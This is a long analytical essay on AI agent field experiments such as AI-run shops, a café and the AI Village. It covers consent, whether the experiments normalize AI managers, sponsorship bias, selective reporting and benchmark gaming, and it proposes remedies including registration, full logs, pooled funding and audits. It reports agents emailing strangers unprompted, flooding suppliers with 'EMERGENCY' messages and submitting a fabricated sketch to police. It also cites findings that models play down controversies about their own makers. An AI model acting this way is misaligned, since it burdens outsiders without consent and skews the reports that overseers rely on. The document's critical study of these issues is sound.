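Researchers could measure resignation better with an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about an agent that fails, an agent that does well, or something unrelated. They could then ask whether AI managers are inevitable and which decisions a person should have to approve. If those who read about an agent were more likely to expect AI managers but wanted just as many human checks as the others, the stories would have changed their forecasts without making them less cautious.

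### Who gains when AI managers seem ordinary

Andon Labs describes its aim on Y Combinator as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and it now offers a platform for running them. It would have more potential customers if business owners regarded AI managers as normal. But every competitor would share that benefit, while Andon Labs alone paid for the shop and the café. A firm of about ten people has a much stronger reason to make itself famous than to change public opinion for a whole industry.

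Andon Labs' publicity also depends on AI managers seeming strange, although its platform would sell better if they seemed normal. In *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Sherwood News asked Luna about union busting and whether an AI deserves to be paid. The article works because readers don't expect a shop's chief executive to be software, and nobody would publish such an interview if half the shops on the street were run by AI.

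Developers can also suffer from a trial they didn't run. Anthropic had no part in running the experiment, but the email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw several comments from people outraged that Anthropic would contact anyone in this way. The AI Village is run by a charity that sells no agents, so a commercial motive can't explain every experiment that puts agents in front of the public.

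### Whether acceptance runs ahead of safety

Defenders of the experiments, including Andon Labs' founders in Observer, often say that agents are coming anyway. One reader of Ploum's essay saw such talk as a way to manufacture consent, because people who believe they have no choice stop objecting. The founders' claim has some support. The agent that wrote to Schneier said it had a server, $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Almost anyone could set up such an agent, even if Andon Market closed.

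But that argument supports testing agents more than publicising the tests. Even if the founders are right that agents will manage shops anyway, the founders could still influence how soon that happens and which safeguards people come to expect.

Supporters of public trials expect them to make people warier. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo imagined viewers who found the agents adorable but also "sneaky sometimes", and who realised that better versions might replace nearly all jobs. Urja Risal, an AI researcher who visited the Stockholm café, hoped customers would think about what Mona would do if someone got injured. Some coverage seems to have had this effect on at least one person, who is quoted in the headline of Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*.

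Ploum would reply that a funny failure makes people want a better agent rather than no agent. Plausibly, some readers do react that way, but this reply makes the charge hard to test. If a profitable shop normalizes AI by showing that it works, and a bankrupt one also does so by being endearing, no result could count against the charge. To make it testable, a critic would need to say in advance which reaction would show that people had become warier.

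The general public may also be the wrong group to watch. Shop owners and executives decide whether to put an agent in charge of staff, and most of their employees and customers have little say. When Petersson told chief operating officers in June 2026 that people in their job might not have many colleagues in future, Slack's Sarah Walker asked a practical question about how the agents would cope in a company where many people and tools interact. One question from one audience is little evidence, but a few thousand executives could come to accept such agents before they are safe, without any change in the national polls.

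### Consent

Willison thought it unethical for the Stockholm café experiment to take time from people who hadn't agreed to take part. This objection doesn't depend on whether the experiment changes anyone's attitude to AI. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. When Mona made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison wanted a person to approve any action that affects outsiders.

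Binksmith defended the AI Village by saying that the emails wasted very little time, which is numerically right. If 300 people each lost a minute, the total would be five hours. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes a reply in which Binksmith also argued that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is valuable. On the forum Hacker News, one reader doubted that a thank-you email could count as affecting someone without consent, since relatives send meaningless emails too. Another replied that nobody had decided to thank Pike, so the email was spam.

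Hickey gave a better reason to care about one email. Agents can write to strangers at almost no cost, so if this becomes acceptable, people will have to treat every message as suspect and spend time filtering it. Each sender could still truthfully say that their own agent wasted only a minute of someone's time. The consent objection and the worry about normalization support each other, but the consent objection holds even if the prediction is wrong, because Pike didn't want the email and nobody asked him before it was sent.

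Researchers sometimes involve people without asking them. To study racial discrimination, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and published the results in 2004. Asking the employers first would have ruined the study, because they would have behaved differently. The AI Village had no such reason to write to Pike without asking, because volunteers could have received the thank-you notes instead. In Stockholm, a member of staff could have looked at Mona's sketch before the police did. The sketch would have been just as wrong, so Andon Labs would have learned the same thing about its agent.

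Workers differ because they choose the job and Andon Labs pays them for it, but their consent covers only what they knew when they gave it. Grzelczak knew from the interview that his manager would be an AI, but he could hardly have known that it would forget his holidays, and an applicant who doesn't know that Luna is an AI hasn't agreed to work for one.

Whoever set up the agent that wrote to Schneier had thought about some of these problems. The agent listed three rules it had to follow. They barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, from forging documents or getting around identity checks, and from claiming to be human, but not from contacting strangers.

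## What sponsorship does to results, and which safeguards help

Nobody seems to have measured whether sponsorship makes the published results of agent field experiments less reliable, which is a separate question from consent and normalization. Medical researchers call this effect sponsorship bias, meaning that results or conclusions systematically tilt towards the sponsor's interests.

Evidence on how sponsorship affects results is much weaker in AI than in medicine. The closest attempt in AI, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), simulates an evaluator that sells developers extra test attempts and early information about its benchmarks. In two runs with language models playing the companies, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened slightly, which suggests the direction of the effect but not its size. The paper also outlines a study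 of developers that sponsor benchmarks, but the researchers haven't run it.

### Sponsored drug trials

The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on side effects was too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies differed from the others (ratio 1.37, interval 0.64 to 2.93).

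The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The flaws that standard checks look for therefore didn't explain the difference. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of the other studies did (a ratio of 0.83), so some of the bias came from how people wrote up the findings.

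Part of this may have an innocent explanation, which is that companies mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to expect will work, but that explanation fails when two companies each test their own drug against the other's. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, masked the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials of antipsychotics, then asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. If each side had an even chance, the sponsor's drug would be favoured in at least 27 of 30 trials about four times in a million.

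California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports that Eli Lilly funded five trials of its drug Zyprexa against Janssen's Risperdal, and all five favoured Zyprexa. Three out of four of Janssen's own trials favoured Risperdal.

### How a trial can tilt without a false number

Both companies may have accurately reported trials that compared the drugs under different conditions. Heres and colleagues found that trials by rival companies allowed Risperdal doses of up to 12 mg a day, although higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Some trials capped Zyprexa at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose. Two trials treated a drug as equivalent to its rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. Some reports mentioned unfavourable results only in a single sentence at the end, or left them out.

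Heres and colleagues called most of these problems subtle. They had no proof that the problems had changed any result, and they did not accuse the sponsors of deliberately misleading anyone. They also found that independent trials were often too small to support firm conclusions.

The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), which summarizes the review by Lundh and colleagues, lists the points at which a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to "spin" in the conclusions. Three of them apply easily to an experiment in which an agent runs a shop.

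| The sponsor's choice | In a drug trial | In a shop run by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare with | A rival drug at a poor dose | The company's own previous model, or a rival model in a scaffold that doesn't suit it |
| What to measure | One symptom scale out of several | Sales, or profit before wages and computing |
| What to publish | The favourable results in detail | The best month, the best site or the best stories |

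A shop's organiser can have good reasons for each of these choices. Anthropic's profit chart for Project Vend leaves unclear whether it counts labour. That raises the problem in the second row, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

### The best of several months

The effect of publishing only the best result is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent runs several identical shops for a month, and their profits differ only by luck and follow a bell curve. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that one shop's profit is less than *x* standard deviations above the average. The probability that all *N* shops stay below that level is Φ(*x*)ᴺ, which gives the distribution of the best one. On average, the best of five shops lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. (Dave and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln *N*), which gives 1.79 and 2.15. It is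 accurate only when *N* is very large.)

Now suppose each shop loses $300 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $500.

| Shops | Expected result of the best one | Chance that at least one makes a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$300 | 27% |
| 5 | +$280 | 80% |
| 10 | +$470 | 96% |

A company that ran five such shops and published only the best could therefore report a real, documented profit, even though the shops lose money on average. If it wanted a funny failure, it could publish the worst of the five instead, which would have an expected loss of about $880.

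A reader who knew that there were five shops and how much their profits varied could correct for the selection by subtracting 1.16 standard deviations. A reader who sees only one month's profit can't work out either fact.

Picking the best of five months at one shop inflates profit less than picking the best of five separate shops, because the months share the same premises and many of the same customers. If half the variance in profit is common to all five months, the best month's expected advantage is √0.5, or about 0.71, times what it would be for the best of five separate shops. The best month's expected profit would then be about $110, which would still make a losing shop look profitable.

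There is no evidence that any organiser of an agent field experiment has picked its results like this. Andon Labs reported the combined sales of its seven vending machines, and Anthropic combined its sites in its chart, so neither singled out its best machine.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

This kind of selection has happened on LMArena, which ranks models by public vote. The site let developers test unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and release whichever version they liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced 27 such versions to Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google.

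To see what a company could gain from this, they submitted two copies of the same model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had seemed good enough to release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study began because they suspected the site was showing Cohere's model to voters less often than rival models.

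LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine. LMArena saw nothing wrong with helping companies find their best model. It estimated that picking the best of 50 tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would gradually remove that gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation that showed much larger gains, but LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to assume. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports this simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

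LMArena had a weaker case for dismissing the 17-point difference between the identical copies as within the margin of error. Noise causes the problem, because when a developer picks the highest of several noisy scores, that score is partly due to luck. The margins in that test were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the best of 27 identical models would be expected to score about 20 points too high. LMArena's lower estimate is plausible for scores based on more votes.

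New votes are a good remedy because the luck in the old ones doesn't carry over. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the renamed site's policy as of April 2026, still allows private tests of several versions. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. It also won't pause or stop a released model's test once it has begun. A shop's organiser could adopt both rules by promising to keep the shop open and keep reporting for six months after announcing a profit.

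### A benchmark whose sponsor had the answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems when OpenAI unveiled o3, which scored just over 25%. The public did not learn that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until the day of the unveiling.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its role, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers until a contractor complained publicly. The contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems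 that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports more than 60 contributors.

A developer that has the answers could train a model on them. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI did, and o3's score may have been fair. But the late disclosure made it reasonable to doubt the score, and outsiders had no way to settle that doubt.

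Epoch AI apologised and promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and access to data from the start. It also began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Withholding the solutions protects the test better than disclosure alone, although OpenAI still gets the questions and could in theory hire mathematicians to answer them. The closest equivalent in a field experiment is a site that the developer doesn't control, such as the newsroom where Anthropic let journalists test its vending agent.

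### Where the medical comparison fails

Researchers can measure sponsorship bias in medicine because most trial reports include the funding source and many trials are similar enough to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* notes that the papers in the Cochrane review covered more than 8,000 trials. Researchers would need about 126 sponsored trials and 126 independent ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 76% favourable results. There are perhaps a few dozen well-known agent trials, and one startup ran many of them.

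It is also hard to define a favourable result. A drug company wants its drug to work, but the organiser of an agent trial can gain from a failure, as Nof1 did when it raised funding after most of the models in its trading contest lost money. Counting the results that suited sponsors would therefore require first deciding what each sponsor wanted. Models also change much faster than drugs. A rival laboratory can test the same molecule ten years later, but a developer may retire a model before an independent team has found premises to repeat the trial.

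A sponsor sometimes has more need of accurate results than outsiders do. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found that independent studies reported larger benefits from statins, a class of heart drugs, than industry-sponsored studies did. One plausible reason is that a company about to pay for human trials loses a lot of money if its animal results are too optimistic. Anthropic similarly needs to know whether its agents can work unsupervised before it sells them for that purpose.

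Even so, 94.7% of the industry-sponsored animal studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, against 75.0% of the others. Chance could only barely explain that difference. If it is real, the sponsored studies' conclusions were more favourable to the drug than their measurements were, and readers of a developer's report on its own agent might reasonably trust the measurements more than the forecasts.

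### Disclosing payments and approval rights

With disclosure, readers know which of the choices above to check, though a sponsor can still make any of them. Disclosure takes almost no effort unless a contract forbids it, as OpenAI's did at first.

In medicine, sponsorship bias persists even though most trials declare their funding. Many of the declarations don't explain what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins with other drugs. Of these, 95 declared industry funding, but only 20 of the 95 explained the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed the data or helped to write the paper.

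A useful statement about an AI-run shop would disclose who paid the rent, wages and computing bill, who could change or block the report, and any other business between the parties. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published such a statement for Project Vend. METR disclosed much of this information about its test of an OpenAI model, including OpenAI's right to block some conclusions, but that was a laboratory test, not a field experiment.

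Epoch AI now names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations it has worked with. It doesn't say how much each paid, and it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Developers tend to ask for a different kind of disclosure. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and the methods for drawing out its abilities, but the list doesn't include payments or approval rights.

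### Registering the plan in advance

A registered plan states what the organisers will measure, and for how long, before they know the result. For a shop, they might commit to running one model from March to August, counting profit after wages and computing costs, and publishing within two months whatever happens. This would prevent them from choosing the measure or the closing date afterwards. If they registered every shop, readers would also notice when a report was missing.

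The main drawback of committing to a plan is less flexibility. Project Vend's organisers learned more from odd orders nobody had planned for than from the snacks. Organisers with a plan can still learn from such surprises, as long as the report separates what they set out to measure from what they found by chance.

Evidence from medicine gives little sign that public protocols reduce results that favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of those with a public protocol and 84.0% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is a weak test of registration, because doctors may cite successful trials more often, only 50 trials lacked a public protocol, and a sponsor can publish a protocol after the results are in. But even with registration,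 a sponsor can still choose an easy comparison.

Heres and colleagues' solution to that problem was to ask the rival company to suggest the dose of its own drug. The organiser of a contest between models could likewise let each developer propose the settings or scaffold for its own entry before the start.

Registration is feasible in AI research. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) describes a preregistered test of whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI did, but the test found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. None of the best-known agent field experiments seems to have registered a plan, though Kaggle did something similar when it said in advance which games would decide its official chess ranking.

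### Publishing full logs and accounts

A complete log lets outsiders count the ordinary sales as well as the memorable blunders, so the organiser can't choose which episodes they see. It won't show whether the organiser also ran a second shop and never reported it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators share as much as possible by default, and enough for others to repeat the work where feasible. A log is more valuable for a real shop than for a simulation because nobody can repeat a month in a shop exactly.

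The AI Village has given researchers more than a year of its agents' transcripts, and Alpha Arena's first-season trades were visible on a public blockchain. A shop would have to remove more private material from its logs, but it could avoid most of this difficulty by publishing a one-page income statement. Monthly figures for sales, stock, wages, rent and computing would answer the main question about Andon Market without exposing customers' private information. The shop's screens show its sales, but Andon Labs hasn't published the other figures.

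Organisers already use models to search long logs for misconduct. The findings in *Corporate Loyalty* are a reason to use models from more than one developer, because a model that judges its own developer leniently in conversation might do the same when it reviews a log.

### Pooling the money

An evaluator with one large customer may soften a report to keep the contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If six developers contributed equally, one that withdrew in anger would cut the fund by a sixth. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that evaluators should not depend on a single funder or have AI companies on their boards.

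Pooling money removes much of the pressure to please one developer, but if the industry body chooses which projects to fund, it may prefer questions that all its members like. Every developer benefits when agents look ready for work, so trials that compare an agent with a competent human shopkeeper could still go unfunded.

No agent field experiment seems to have used such a fund. The AI Village comes closer because it has several donors, but one was expected to cover most of its budget.

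### Guaranteeing access

Open Philanthropy has warned that outside evaluators already have significantly limited access. Guaranteed access would let critical testers work on the same terms as friendly ones. According to Dave and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work that cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when evaluators should step aside.

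Giving outsiders access takes up a developer's staff time and risks leaks, so the developer can reasonably demand security checks. The problem is smaller for most field experiments because the agents run on models that anyone can buy, but outsiders still lack access to the shop. Anthropic's newsroom trial came closest to providing it, but Anthropic chose the newsroom. A stronger version would reserve a few weeks each year for researchers not selected by the developer or the evaluation startup.

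### Rules for independent assessors

Lawmakers have begun to regulate outside assessment, but they have focused on much larger dangers than an AI agent running a shop badly. The dates and terms below come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), DLA Piper (2026), CIO Dive and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
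|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026, with annual audits from 2028 | Compulsory audits of large developers |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | A framework for outside verification and a register of AI auditors |
| White House accord with six companies | Deadline of 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors to monitor model safety |
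| Virginia, SB 384 | Enacted by July 2026 | A study of independent verification organisations |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, as of July 2026 | Federal licensing of such organisations |

Illinois has the strictest terms. Its auditors must be independent and suitably experienced, and developers must give them all the material they need. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these auditors check whether a developer follows its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties. Their audits would not cover an agent that gives away tungsten cubes or a company that publishes only its best month.

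Audits also raise the question of who pays again. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors under the White House accord, and the article disclosed that Desai's firm sells such assessments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a company could advertise that it had passed an audit of something its customers didn't care about.

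Voluntary standards have a wider scope. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which gives guidance for outside evaluators. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The organiser of a shop could follow such guidance, or borrow the Illinois rules on independence and access, without waiting for a law to require it.

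A full audit would be too expensive for a small trial. If an accountant charged $5,000 to check the books of Andon Labs' seven vending machines, the fee would have exceeded a third of their total sales through August 2025. The same fee would be a minor expense for a firm that had put $100,000 into a shop, and the audit would show readers whether the shop made money after wages and computing.
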